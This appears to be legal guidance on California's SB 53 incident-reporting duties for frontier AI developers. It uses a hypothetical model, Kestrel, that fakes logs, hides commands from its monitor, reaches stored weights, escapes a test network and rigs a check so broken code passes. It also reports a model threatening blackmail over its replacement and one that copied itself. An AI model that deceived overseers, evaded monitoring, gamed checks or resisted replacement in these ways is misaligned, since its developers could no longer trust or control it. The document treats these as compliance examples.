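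| Claude 4, an Anthropic model, indicated an intent to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it | Blackmail is a threat and not a deception, and researchers had built the scenario |
| A model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version | It comes closest, but it happened in an experiment |

The committee noted that all these behaviours occurred in research settings, and that experts disagree considerably about the risk from deceptive AI.

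#### Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour

The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls, not all testing.

Suppose Larkspur tests Kestrel's hacking skills on a sealed network, and Kestrel escapes the network and edits the session record to hide it. The exception does not apply, because Larkspur designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether Kestrel would deceive Larkspur's staff. Larkspur also cannot rely on the exception if Kestrel learns during reinforcement learning to fool the program that scores its work, because training is not an evaluation.

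The best evidence of a test's purpose is a document written before the test. In it, a developer can record which behaviours it is trying to elicit and which temptations it has planted, such as a fake password or a gap in the monitoring. If the document lists deceiving monitors and the model then does so, the exception applies. A company will be much less convincing if it first describes a test as a deception test after the model has deceived someone.

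Open-ended tests that look for any misbehaviour are difficult to classify. They are arguably designed to elicit deception, among other things, but if that were enough, a developer could put almost all its testing outside the Act by describing it broadly. Conduct that continues beyond a deception test is also difficult to classify. If Kestrel takes the planted bait, then leaves the test environment and alters the company's real logs, Larkspur should treat the later conduct as potentially reportable because it took place outside the test. Neither answer depends on whether the model appeared to recognise that it was in a test, because the Act refers to the design of the evaluation.

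#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

The last element excludes most everyday dishonesty. If a programmer asks Kestrel to fix a bug and the model alters the check so that the broken code passes, it has deceived Larkspur's staff and defeated a kind of control. But the event is weak evidence about the chance of mass casualties.

The Act does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase. The natural choice for a large developer is its latest assessment of catastrophic risk, since its framework must already describe how it makes one. Larkspur can then ask whether the event shows that this assessment understated the risk. Deception that reveals an existing risk probably still counts, though a company might argue that it does not *increase* the risk. The Act uses the word "demonstrates", and almost no deception would qualify if revealing an existing risk were not enough.

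Much depends on which control the model got around. Suppose Larkspur assumed in its assessment that a monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions, and the event shows that Kestrel can reduce that figure to 50%. The share of dangerous actions the monitor misses has risen from 5% to 50%, so if there is no other safeguard, the risk it was meant to contain has risen tenfold. Getting around a spelling checker would not change the assessment.

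The size of the original risk also matters, but the Act gives no guidance on it. A tenfold rise from one in a billion is a large relative increase but a tiny absolute one. A developer can consider the model's other capabilities and its permissions. Deception is stronger evidence of catastrophic risk if tests show that the model can give expert help with biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. A model that can change training code or access the stored weights could do more harm in an hour of unmonitored work than one that only drafts emails.

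Larkspur can also rerun the task to see how often the behaviour recurs. One odd result in 10,000 runs is weaker evidence than one in 20, although a rare behaviour can still matter in a model that performs millions of tasks a day. The company's response is also evidence. If it suspends internal use of Kestrel, withdraws the model's permissions or rewrites its risk assessment, it will have difficulty arguing that the event showed no material increase in risk.

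Suppose Larkspur's model Kestrel runs training experiments overnight in May. For nine nights it sends some of its commands through a script that the monitor does not record, fills the log with false entries and gains access to the stored weights. Tests have shown that Kestrel is an expert hacker, and Larkspur's framework relies on the monitor to contain that ability. Larkspur must report this, even though nobody has been hurt and Kestrel has never left the company. If researchers had left the script unmonitored on purpose, to see whether Kestrel would exploit it, the same behavior would fall within the exception for evaluations designed to elicit it.

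### How lawmakers narrowed the definition

The bill defined the four kinds of incident more broadly in the summer of 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists amendments on 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, the last a week before the Assembly passed the bill. The table compares the 8 July version, as described in the committee's July analysis, with the two definitions in the final Act, which AGORA reproduces.

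| Kind | Bill of 8 July 2025 | Business and Professions Code, as enacted | Labor Code, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or tampering | Any unauthorised access, change or copying | Only with death or bodily injury | Only with death, bodily injury or property damage or loss |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Same words | Same words |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury |
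| Deception of the developer | No need to show increased risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Models covered | Foundation models | Frontier models | Foundation models |

The July amendments would have added a fifth kind, the first crossing of a danger threshold, which lawmakers later dropped.

The committee's September analysis lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. One change limits some kinds of incident to events that "actually result in harm", but the analysis does not name the kinds. Strictly, the description fits only theft of weights, which previously required no harm. Loss of control already required harm, and the changes removed property damage as a trigger. Deception must now increase risk but still need not cause harm. An Assembly floor analysis repeats the list and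 describes reportable incidents as ones "that have materialized", which is a poor description of deception.

Lawmakers kept the wording of "catastrophic harm" but narrowed its meaning by changing the definition of "catastrophic risk." In early July, that definition covered losses from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and it included models that only assisted in a cyberattack. Under that draft, Larkspur would have had to report the gang's $1.4 billion attack, even though hackers directed every step. Lawmakers also widened the definition in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

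It is hard to find out why lawmakers made these changes. Wiener told the committee on 11 September that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration" on the floor amendments. He summarized the changes to revenue thresholds, penalties and confidential summaries but not those to the incident definitions, and nobody at the hearing asked about the definitions. When the SF Public Press asked his staff to say who had made individual edits to the bill, a spokesperson replied that they were unable to answer. A court would therefore find little in the record to show what lawmakers meant by "materially increased".

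### The second definition, in the Labor Code

Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines a critical safety incident separately for the whistleblower chapter. Unlike the reporting definition, it covers all foundation models and includes theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property.

Suppose thieves use Kestrel's stolen weights to wipe a retailer's servers, causing $3 million of damage but no injuries. This is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code but not under the theft clause in the Business and Professions Code, so the theft clause doesn't require Larkspur to report it. Because the same Act contains both definitions, a court would probably conclude that lawmakers deliberately left property damage out of the reporting duty.

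The Labor Code definition matters mainly for deciding who has whistleblower protection. A "covered employee" is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose job is to prevent thefts that would cause only financial damage can be a covered employee, even though her employer would never have to report such a theft. To be protected, she must still disclose a violation of the Act or a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and a $3 million loss alone will not usually be enough.

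The theft might itself count as property loss, since weights are valuable even if the owner still has the original. The reporting chapter defines property to include intangible property, but the whistleblower chapter does not repeat that definition, so this is unclear.

### The questions in order

A developer can work through the following questions as soon as it learns of an event. It should answer all of them even after a "yes", because an event can be more than one kind of critical safety incident and the report must give the reasons it qualifies.

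1. Was the model one of the developer's own frontier models when the event happened? If not, SB 53 does not require a report, though a developer may choose to send one.
2. Did anyone die or suffer a bodily injury, however slight? If not, go to question 5.
3. Did the death or injury result from someone gaining access to the model's weights, changing them or copying them without authorisation? If so, report it.
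4. Did the model go past a limit that its developer or user had set, or keep going after someone tried to stop it, and did this cause the death or injury? If so, report it as a loss of control.
5. Did the model give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control? If not, or if one of the exclusions from catastrophic risk applies, go to question 7.
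6. Was harm on a catastrophic scale foreseeable, and did any harm result? If the harm passed the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, report it. If it was smaller, the law is unsettled, and reporting is the safer course.
7. Did the model hide or misstate something in order to get around its developer's controls or monitoring? If not, go to question 10.
8. Did this happen entirely within a test whose written plan aimed to elicit that behaviour? If so, go to question 10.
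9. Does the event show that the catastrophic risk is materially higher than the developer's last assessment assumed? If so, report it, even if nobody has come to harm.
10. If no answer so far requires a report, could a later fact change that? Stolen weights may still be in circulation, or a victim's injuries may not yet be known. Keep the file open and go through the questions again when something new comes to light.
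11. If the event does qualify, does it pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury? If so, the 24-hour deadline applies as well.

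## Filing the 15-day report

Under section 22757.13(c)(1), a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The developer has to work out when that period starts and ends, and often has to complete the state's form before it fully understands what happened.

### Who files

Every frontier developer must file, whatever its revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) wrongly limits the duty to large frontier developers, and a startup that relied on it could miss a filing. The section, as published by Counsel Stack in May 2026, applies to "a frontier developer", without the word "large". The mistake is easy to make because the July 2025 draft did apply only to large developers, and the final Act's penalty clause names only them, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) shows.

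The Act encourages but does not require reports about models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The four kinds of critical safety incident all refer, directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk, to frontier models, so this provision probably covers events that would qualify if the model were larger. Suppose Larkspur trains a small model for factory robots with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the model ignores a stop command and injures a worker. Larkspur can report the injury through the same portal, with no deadline. The Act's exemption from public records requests appears to cover this report too, because it applies to any incident report Cal OES receives under the section.

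### When the clock starts

The Act does not define "discovering", and the choice of meaning can move the deadline by more than a week.

Suppose that in March 2027 the Act is unchanged and Larkspur's staff let a new internal version of Kestrel maintain the company's training computers at night. On Monday 1 March an engineer notices that some commands are missing from Kestrel's log and stops the jobs. On Thursday 4 March a colleague finds that Kestrel wrote a script that overwrites log entries with copies of old ones. On Tuesday 9 March a review team confirms that Kestrel used the hidden commands to gain access to stored model weights, and that this is a critical safety incident of the deception type.

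| What counts as discovering the incident | Clock starts | Last day to file |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the first sign of trouble | 1 March | 16 March |
| Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident happened | 4 March | 19 March |
| Confirming the incident | 9 March | 24 March |

The wording favours 9 March as the discovery date, because the developer has to discover "the critical safety incident". On 1 March the engineer had found only a gap in a log, which a full disk could have caused.

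Wiener's earlier bill, *SB 1047*, points the same way. It would have started a 72-hour clock when a developer learned of an incident, or when it learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. SB 53 has no second trigger. A company could argue that lawmakers knew how to write one and chose not to. The argument is reasonable but not strong, since SB 1047 never became law and lawmakers didn't explain the change.

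The best argument for an earlier date is an analogy to other areas of California law. When the time limit for a lawsuit runs from discovery of an injury, courts generally start it once the injured person has reason to suspect wrongdoing, even without proof. A court that took this approach would probably choose 4 March, when Larkspur had evidence that Kestrel was faking its log. It could choose 1 March if the gap was suspicious enough on its own. The Act's instruction to construe it liberally would also support an earlier date.

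The synopsis of the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes reports as due within 15 days "of the incident", so the 15 days would begin before anyone at Larkspur knew of a problem. This is almost certainly loose drafting, since the body of the same analysis counts from discovery, as the Act does.

Even on the reading that gives the latest deadline, a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its legal analysis, because the Act counts from discovery of the incident. If Larkspur knew all the relevant facts on 9 March but its lawyers first compared them with the Act on 22 March, the review team had still discovered the incident by 9 March, even if no one had yet classified it under the Act. Counting from the lawyers' meeting would give a deadline of 6 April and let Larkspur set its own deadline by choosing when to hold the meeting.

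California law generally treats an employer as knowing what its employees learn in their work and ought to pass on. If the colleague who found the script on 4 March emailed a manager who was on holiday, Larkspur probably could not argue that it learned of the script only when the manager came back.

The section does not require a developer to look for incidents. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies them and follow that process, but a smaller one has no such duty. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. That summer, according to KQED, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to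 its own testing. A Cal OES official told a hearing that the attack fell short of the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. If it had met the threshold, OpenAI's 15 days would have started only when OpenAI found the connection or had reason to suspect it, even though Hugging Face already knew of the attack.

Larkspur should aim to file by 16 March, the only date in the table that meets the deadline under all three readings. It should also record who learned what and when, in case it files later and has to defend the date. The choice of reading would matter more under the two-day limit that Wiblin says the state's November 2026 plan includes. Counting from 1 March, Larkspur would then have to file by 3 March, six days before its review team had an answer.

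### How to count the days

The Act does not explain how to count the 15 days, so California's general rule applies. The count excludes the first day and includes the last, unless the last day is a holiday. Counsel Stack's *California § 6800* reproduces this rule from the Government Code, and FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure* has the same rule in section 12. In the example, 1 March does not count, so 2 March is day 1 and 16 March is day 15. Weekends and holidays in between count because the Act refers to "days", not business days.

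If day 15 is a Saturday, Sunday or other holiday, the deadline moves to the next day that is none of these. This rule is in section 12a of the Code of Civil Procedure and applies to deadlines in any California code (Public.Law, *Code of Civil Procedure section 12a*). In a 1964 case about a three-day limit that ended on a Sunday, the Supreme Court of California accepted a filing made that Monday.

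Fifteen days is two weeks and a day, so the last day always falls one weekday later than the discovery. The weekend rule therefore helps in two cases:

- If Larkspur discovers an incident on a Friday, day 15 is a Saturday and the report is due on Monday, day 17.
- If it discovers one on a Saturday, day 15 is a Sunday and the report is due on Monday, day 16.

Holidays can add more time, but not all of them do. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 135* leaves out Columbus Day in October and Admission Day on 9 September, among others, so a developer should not count on an extension when day 15 falls on one of those.

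The extension applies even though a developer can fill in the online form on a Sunday. In *DeLeon v. Bay Area Rapid Transit Dist.* (1983), Frankie DeLeon sued a transit agency after a fall on its stairs. Her six-month limit ended on Christmas Day, and the trial court dismissed the case as a day late because she filed on 26 December. The Supreme Court of California reversed, holding that section 12a states the general rule and that an exception needs "a clear expression" in the statute. SB 53 contains no such expression.

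The court distinguished some older cases in which candidates for election had to file papers at least a certain number of days before the vote. Those deadlines count backwards from a fixed date, and a late filing reduces the time officials have to print ballots. The SB 53 deadline runs forwards from an event, as the deadline in DeLeon did. Still, a developer would have to argue for the extension, so it is a poor reason to wait until Monday.

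### Where the report goes

Developers file the report through Cal OES's secure portal, which they can reach by a link or a QR code. Cal OES describes submissions as confidential. Its page does not show the form's questions, so a company preparing in advance has to work from the list in the statute.

The Act requires Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism and requires developers to report to Cal OES, but it has no provision for portal failures. A developer that can't submit its report through the portal should save evidence of the attempt, contact Cal OES another way and submit the form when the portal works again. It should keep a copy of whatever it sends, with the time of submission.

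Developers may one day be able to comply by following a federal rule instead. Cal OES would first have to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter, and the developer would have to tell Cal OES that it intends to comply by following it. The federal rule need not require any report to California, so Cal OES might not receive one. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rule would also be violating SB 53.

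### What the report contains

Section 22757.13(a) lists four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

An incident may have more than one date. Kestrel's conduct in the example lasted several nights, and a theft of weights that leads to an injury months later has two dates. The safest approach is to give all the dates and label each one. The date of discovery is not on the list, but including it shows the state how the developer counted its 15 days.

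To explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, the developer should name the kind of incident and then give a fact for each element. The Act asks for a short description, although the committee's September analysis calls it "a detailed description". The last item, whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, needs a yes or no. The Act does not define internal use, so if the answer is arguable, a sentence on who was using the model will help.

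A report from Larkspur might read like this:

> **Incident report from Larkspur, 12 March 2027**
>
> Date: The incident took place on the nights of 23 to 28 February 2027. An engineer noticed missing log entries on 1 March, a colleague found the script responsible on 4 March, and a review team confirmed the incident on 9 March.
>
> Reasons it qualifies: Kestrel, a Larkspur frontier model, used deceptive techniques against Larkspur to subvert its monitoring during routine maintenance work, outside any evaluation. In its last assessment of catastrophic risk, Larkspur assumed that the command log would reveal any attempt by Kestrel to reach stored model weights. The log did not reveal this attempt, and Larkspur now considers the risk materially higher than it had assessed.
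>
> Description: Kestrel ran maintenance jobs on Larkspur's training computers. On six nights it replaced log entries with copies of older ones. This hid commands that gave Kestrel access to the stored weights of two models. Larkspur stopped the jobs on 1 March and withdrew Kestrel's access on 4 March. It has so far found no evidence that weights left its network, but is still checking. It knows of no injuries.
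>
> Internal use: Yes, only Larkspur staff were using this version of Kestrel.

In the sentence about the weights, Larkspur states what it has found and that it is still searching. If it wrote that no weights had left its network and later found that some had, it might face a claim that it had made a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements also covers nonpublic ones, but its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects an honest early report that turns out to be wrong.

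The sample also leaves out how the script worked. The Act lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from documents they *publish*, but has no matching rule for incident reports. The simpler way to protect technical detail is to leave it out if the four items don't require it.

The list does not require a developer to name the model, explain the cause, estimate the damage or say what it will change, all of which an investigator would want. By contrast, companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and corrective measures, according to Kodama and Chen's summary.

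### Filing early or on day 15

Larkspur could file on 5 March, the day after its engineers found the script, or wait until the last safe day, 16 March. Waiting would give it time to learn more. On 5 March it would not know what the hidden commands had done, and it might be unable to explain why the event showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. If the script turned out to be a harmless bug, Larkspur would have reported an incident that never happened. Its lawyers might also not want the company to state in writing that its own model had deceived it.

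The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that deadlines which assume a company has finished its root-cause analysis lead to premature and unreliable reports, or put unrealistic burdens on the people who write them (Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)). The warning is fair in general, but it applies less to SB 53, which requires no root-cause analysis and lets a developer correct its report afterwards.

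Early filing protects the developer in a dispute over what counts as "discovering" an incident. It also gives the state a chance to act, for instance by warning other agencies about stolen weights while the thieves still have them.

A sensible compromise is for the developer to file as soon as it can give a fact for each element of one kind of incident, and no later than 15 days after the first sign of trouble. In the example, Larkspur can do this on or within a few days of 9 March. If the investigation is unfinished on 16 March but the evidence suggests an incident occurred, Larkspur should file anyway and state which elements it has yet to confirm. If the evidence suggests otherwise, it can wait, but it should record its reasons in writing.

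### Correcting the report

A developer that discovers new information after filing "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. The Act sets no deadline for an amendment and asks for no final report, so the last thing Larkspur tells the state about the Kestrel incident could be that it is still checking. The EU's code, by contrast, requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days after it ends, according to Kodama and Chen.

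A large developer can close this gap for itself by promising in its framework, which it must follow, to file a final report. Even without that promise, Larkspur would be wise to amend its report if it found that weights had left its network, since Cal OES may be relying on the earlier version.

The Act has no procedure for withdrawing a report. If Larkspur later learned that a faulty disk had produced the false entries, it could file an amended report explaining that the event was not a critical safety incident.

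New information that reveals a separate incident requires a new report, not just an amendment. If Larkspur learned in May that an outsider had copied the exposed weights and used them to injure someone, it would have 15 days from that discovery to file the new report.

### How lawmakers arrived at 15 days

The bill already included the 15-day limit by 8 July 2025, when it required reports to go to the Attorney General. Senator Scott Wiener's office describes the reporting duty as drawing on the Working Group's recommendations. The passage the committee quoted from the Working Group's report recommends mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, but it gives no number of days. The committee's analyses don't explain why the bill's author chose 15 days.

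In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection questioned the 15-day deadline. It noted that New York's RAISE bill allowed only 72 hours, and asked whether an effective response to an incident depended on prompt reporting. It also asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat.

Lawmakers responded by keeping the 15-day deadline for the written report and adding a requirement to warn of imminent danger within 24 hours. According to the September analysis, a developer that has alerted law enforcement must still report to Cal OES within 15 days.

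## The 24-hour disclosure for imminent danger

Section 22757.13(c)(2) sets a much shorter deadline for urgent cases. When a frontier developer finds that a critical safety incident creates an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell an authority suited to the incident within 24 hours, usually the police or another emergency service rather than Cal OES.

### What the developer must discover

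The 24 hours start once the developer has discovered both that a critical safety incident has happened and that it puts someone in imminent danger. It may learn these things on different days. Suppose Larkspur discovers on 1 June 2027 that thieves used Kestrel's stolen weights to attack a factory and injured a worker. The factory is safe again, so only the 15-day deadline applies, and the report is due on 16 June. On 10 June Larkspur learns that the same thieves plan to shut down a hospital's ventilators the next night. The 24 hours start then, even if Larkspur has already filed its report.

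The paragraph allows 24 hours without stating when they begin, but discovery of the danger is the natural starting point. A developer could argue about how much it must know before it has "discovered" a danger, as it could with the 15-day deadline. With only a day to act, it should count from the first credible sign. It should also count weekends and holidays, because California's extension for deadlines that end on a holiday concerns the last *day* for doing something and may not cover a deadline in hours.

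The Act does not define "imminent", which ordinarily means about to happen. The harm need not be certain, because the developer only has to discover a *risk* of it. A one-in-five chance that patients lose their ventilators tonight fits the wording better than a near certainty that someone will be ill next year.

Danger to one person is enough to require the 24-hour disclosure, but danger to property alone is not, even if the likely loss is two billion dollars. The threatened injury must also be serious, whereas any bodily injury is enough for a theft of weights or a loss of control to count as a critical safety incident. If Kestrel loses control of a robot arm, the arm breaks a technician's wrist and staff then cut the power, Larkspur must file the 15-day report but does not have to make a 24-hour disclosure.

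The 24-hour deadline applies only if the incident still poses a danger. It can apply before anyone has been hurt, but it does not apply to an incident that killed someone last week and poses no further danger.

### Who to tell

The developer has to tell only one authority, but that authority must suit the nature of the incident. The paragraph mentions law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction, but the word "including" leaves room for other bodies, such as a public health department. If the incident involved ventilators in Ohio, the San Francisco police would be a poor choice. The paragraph does not limit the choice to Californian authorities.

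Cal OES might count as a public safety agency for some incidents, but a developer shouldn't rely on that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its September analysis that law enforcement can respond quickly in ways Cal OES may not be able to. The Cal OES portal page does not mention the 24-hour disclosure. A developer that submits the online form on a Saturday night can't be sure that anyone able to protect the hospital will read it by Sunday.

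Some law firm summaries confuse the 24-hour disclosure with the 15-day report. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a single report to Cal OES, due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk. The alert in the National Law Review makes the same mistake in its list of duties. It later gives the correct trigger but doesn't name a recipient. Davis Wright Tremaine correctly refers to "appropriate authorities", but presents the urgent disclosure as an exception to the 15-day report, which it probably isn't.

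The paragraph ends with the words "as required by law", which are harder to interpret. They are better read as requiring the developer to follow any other law that governs the disclosure, such as one that names a particular agency for a particular danger. The July draft supports this reading, since it required disclosure "in accordance with applicable law". If the words instead meant that a developer must disclose only when another law already requires it to, the paragraph would add almost nothing.

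That draft also required developers to disclose "as soon as practicable", with 24 hours as the outer limit. Lawmakers dropped the phrase, so a developer that discloses after 23 hours meets the deadline. Both committee analyses describe a duty to notify the authorities "immediately", which is advisable but no longer required by the text.

The Act does not require the disclosure to be in writing or in any other particular form, so a telephone call will do. The developer should be careful about what it puts in any follow-up email, because the Act's exemption from public records requests covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES but does not mention disclosures to the police. Other exemptions may protect those disclosures.

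### Whether the 15-day report is still due

Paragraph (1) requires the 15-day report "subject to paragraph (2)". Lawyers use "subject to" to show which of two rules prevails if they conflict, and here the phrase has two plausible readings.

On the first reading, the 24-hour disclosure replaces the report. Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, and "subject to" would have no effect if the second paragraph merely added a duty, because a developer can easily obey both paragraphs. Lawmakers added the phrase after the July draft, presumably for a reason. The synopsis of the September analysis also fits this reading, because it describes reports as due within 15 days "unless the incident presents an imminent threat".

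On the second reading, the developer owes both the 24-hour disclosure and the 15-day report. "Subject to" still has a use, because it stops a developer from claiming that it can wait 15 days before telling anyone about an urgent incident. The two paragraphs also require different acts, since a developer must "report" to Cal OES and "disclose" to a suitable authority. According to the body of the September analysis, developers would "still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES after alerting law enforcement. This is the most direct evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because committee staff had written almost the same sentence in July, before the draft said "subject to", and may have copied it without considering the new words.

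The practical consequences support the second reading. If the disclosure replaced the report, Cal OES would receive reports of every critical safety incident except the most dangerous ones. The Act does not require the police to pass on what they learn. Cal OES's annual report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it could omit the cases lawmakers would most want to know about. The Legislature also found that timely reporting of critical safety incidents to the government is "essential" (AGORA).

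A developer should therefore do both, which adds one short form. It should count the 15 days from discovering the incident, not from calling the police, although the committee's wording could be read to allow a new 15 days after the call.

The difference between "report" and "disclose" creates some doubt about whether a company can be fined for missing the 24-hour disclosure. According to the September analysis, a large developer can be fined if it "fails to report an incident". A company that filed its 15-day report but never warned the police might argue that it had failed only to disclose the incident. The argument is weak, because in ordinary speech someone who tells the police about an incident has reported it.

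### Threats that have not yet hurt anyone

The 24-hour rule covers only danger from a critical safety incident, so a developer must first decide whether the event meets that definition. Every kind of critical safety incident except deception of the developer requires harm to have happened. The rule therefore mostly applies after someone has been hurt, although it looks designed to warn the authorities before that happens.

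Suppose criminals use a stolen copy of Kestrel to take over a town's water plant and raise the dose of a caustic chemical. Twelve residents suffer mouth burns. At 9 p.m. on Friday, Larkspur's security team recognises that the criminals, who still control the plant, are using its stolen model. The theft is a critical safety incident because it has resulted in bodily injury. Anyone who drinks the water may be hurt more seriously, so Larkspur must tell a suitable authority by 9 p.m. on Saturday.

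If the plant's operators had already removed the intruders and flushed the pipes, the danger there would be over and Larkspur would have to file only the 15-day report. The thieves would still have the model and might one day attack another town, but that lasting risk is probably not imminent. If Larkspur found a list of other water plants with next week's dates beside them, it should treat the risk as imminent.

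In the second case, Larkspur finds that Kestrel has given a customer expert-level help in making a nerve agent, and the customer's messages mention a railway station and the coming Sunday. No harm has occurred yet, nobody stole the weights, and Kestrel did what the customer asked without deceiving Larkspur. The event is therefore not a critical safety incident, and SB 53 requires neither the 24-hour disclosure nor the 15-day report.

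The answer could change if fumes from the customer's garage put a neighbour in hospital on Thursday, because harm would then have resulted from the plot. On the broad reading of catastrophic harm, any harm is enough, so the event would be a critical safety incident and the danger on Sunday would trigger the 24-hour deadline.

The committee's bioweapon example suggests that the duty covers the plot even without the neighbour. But the paragraph applies when "a critical safety incident poses" a risk, so there must first be an incident. A court could not easily ignore that requirement, especially since the rule would still cover cases like the water plant with the requirement in place.

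The gap probably arose because lawmakers wrote the 24-hour rule for a wider definition of a critical safety incident. Under the July draft, the definition included any theft of weights and the first crossing of one of the developer's own danger thresholds. If the help with the nerve agent had shown that Kestrel had crossed such a threshold, Larkspur would have had to warn the authorities. By September lawmakers had narrowed the definition but left the rule's trigger almost unchanged. The committee's analyses do not discuss how the narrower definition affected the rule.

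Deception changes how a similar danger is treated. Suppose Kestrel, while running jobs for Larkspur's staff, fakes its logs to hide that it is raising the pressure in a gas pipeline. Nobody has been hurt, but the deception is a critical safety incident if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The 24-hour deadline would then start if an explosion were likely.

Larkspur should call the police about the nerve agent anyway. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services can share, but in an emergency it lets a provider give the government relevant customer messages if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

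### A plan for the 24 hours

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The July draft would also have required the framework to state whom the developer would notify and how quickly. Lawmakers cut that requirement, but a developer can still decide these details in advance, either in the framework, which it must then follow, or in an internal plan.

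The plan should name a duty officer, with a deputy for nights and holidays, who can call the authorities without anyone else's approval. A company that needs its chief executive and general counsel to approve the call could lose most of the 24 hours while one of them is on a plane.

Before calling, the duty officer only needs to decide whether someone could soon die or suffer a serious injury. Lawyers can work out afterwards whether the event was a critical safety incident, and so whether SB 53 required the call. Calling first also means reporting threats that have not yet hurt anyone, which SB 53's requirement may not cover.

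The right authority to notify depends on the danger. The table lists reasonable first choices in the United States, though the Act does not prescribe any of them.

| Danger | First authority to call | Who else to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to people at a known place | Police or fire service for that place | The people at risk, if the developer can reach them |
| A cyberattack on a hospital, water plant or power grid | The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | The operator, and local police if people need to leave |
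| A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The FBI | Local police, and the public health department if anyone may have been exposed |
| A model running out of control at an unknown location | The FBI | The companies whose computers it may be using |
| A threat in another country | That country's police | The FBI, which can contact them |

A call to 911 normally reaches the emergency centre nearest the caller, so Larkspur's staff in California would need the direct number of the centre near the danger. Warning a private hospital is often the quickest way to protect its patients, but it does not satisfy the Act because the hospital is not an authority.

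The caller should explain what is happening, where, who is at risk, what the developer has done to stop it, and how to reach someone at the company at any hour. The caller should also mention any doubts, since "we think this is our model but have not confirmed it" is more useful than waiting until morning to call. The provision requires only disclosure, so the plan should separately specify who can shut the model down.

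The developer should write down, as events happen:

- when each person learned each important fact, and when someone first recognised the danger;
- which authority it called, at what time, whom it spoke to and any case number;
- what it told them, and why it chose that authority;
- if it decided not to call, who made the decision and on what evidence.

The developer should send the authority a short written confirmation after the call. The 15-day form has no question about the urgent disclosure, but the developer can mention it in the incident description so that Cal OES knows which agency to contact.

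## The quarterly summary of risks from internal use

Section 22757.12(d) requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Smaller frontier developers are exempt.

### What the developer must send

"Any assessment" includes one that finds no material danger. The provision that sets up the filing system, section 22757.13(b)(1), refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", and a review that looks for such a risk and doesn't find it fits those words. Larkspur might argue that a July review of Kestrel that found no material danger was not an assessment of "catastrophic risk", because the Act defines that term as a foreseeable and *material* risk, but the review would still have assessed the potential for one.

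The Act doesn't define "assessment". A memo in which the safety team concludes that Kestrel could switch off its monitor is an assessment even if it isn't titled as one, but an engineer's worried chat message probably isn't.

The requirement may also cover assessments made by others, since the text refers to any assessment, not just the developer's own. Outsiders have begun to study internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a review in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was able to examine the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was the first such review to cover several companies. A company that holds such a report on its own models should include it in its next summary.

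The developer can submit a summary without the full assessment. Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the duty omits the words "a summary of", which wrongly suggests that companies must submit the full assessments.

A developer that finished no assessments in the period has nothing to summarise, and the Act does not require it to say so. It should still tell Cal OES in one line, because the agency could otherwise think the developer had missed a filing.

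### Choosing a schedule

The Act does not specify when the first three months begin. For a company that already qualified when the Act took effect on 1 January 2026, the first summary was due by 1 April 2026 on a cautious reading. A company that becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027 should likewise file by 1 April 2027. Fixed dates are safer than counting from the last filing. If a company files each summary two weeks late and counts the next three months from that filing, it will be eight weeks behind after four summaries.

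A developer that wants a different schedule has to specify it and tell Cal OES in writing. The law doesn't require Cal OES to agree, and it gives the agency no procedure for approving or refusing a schedule. Kodama and Chen describe the schedule as "arranged with OES", which suggests a negotiation that the law doesn't require.

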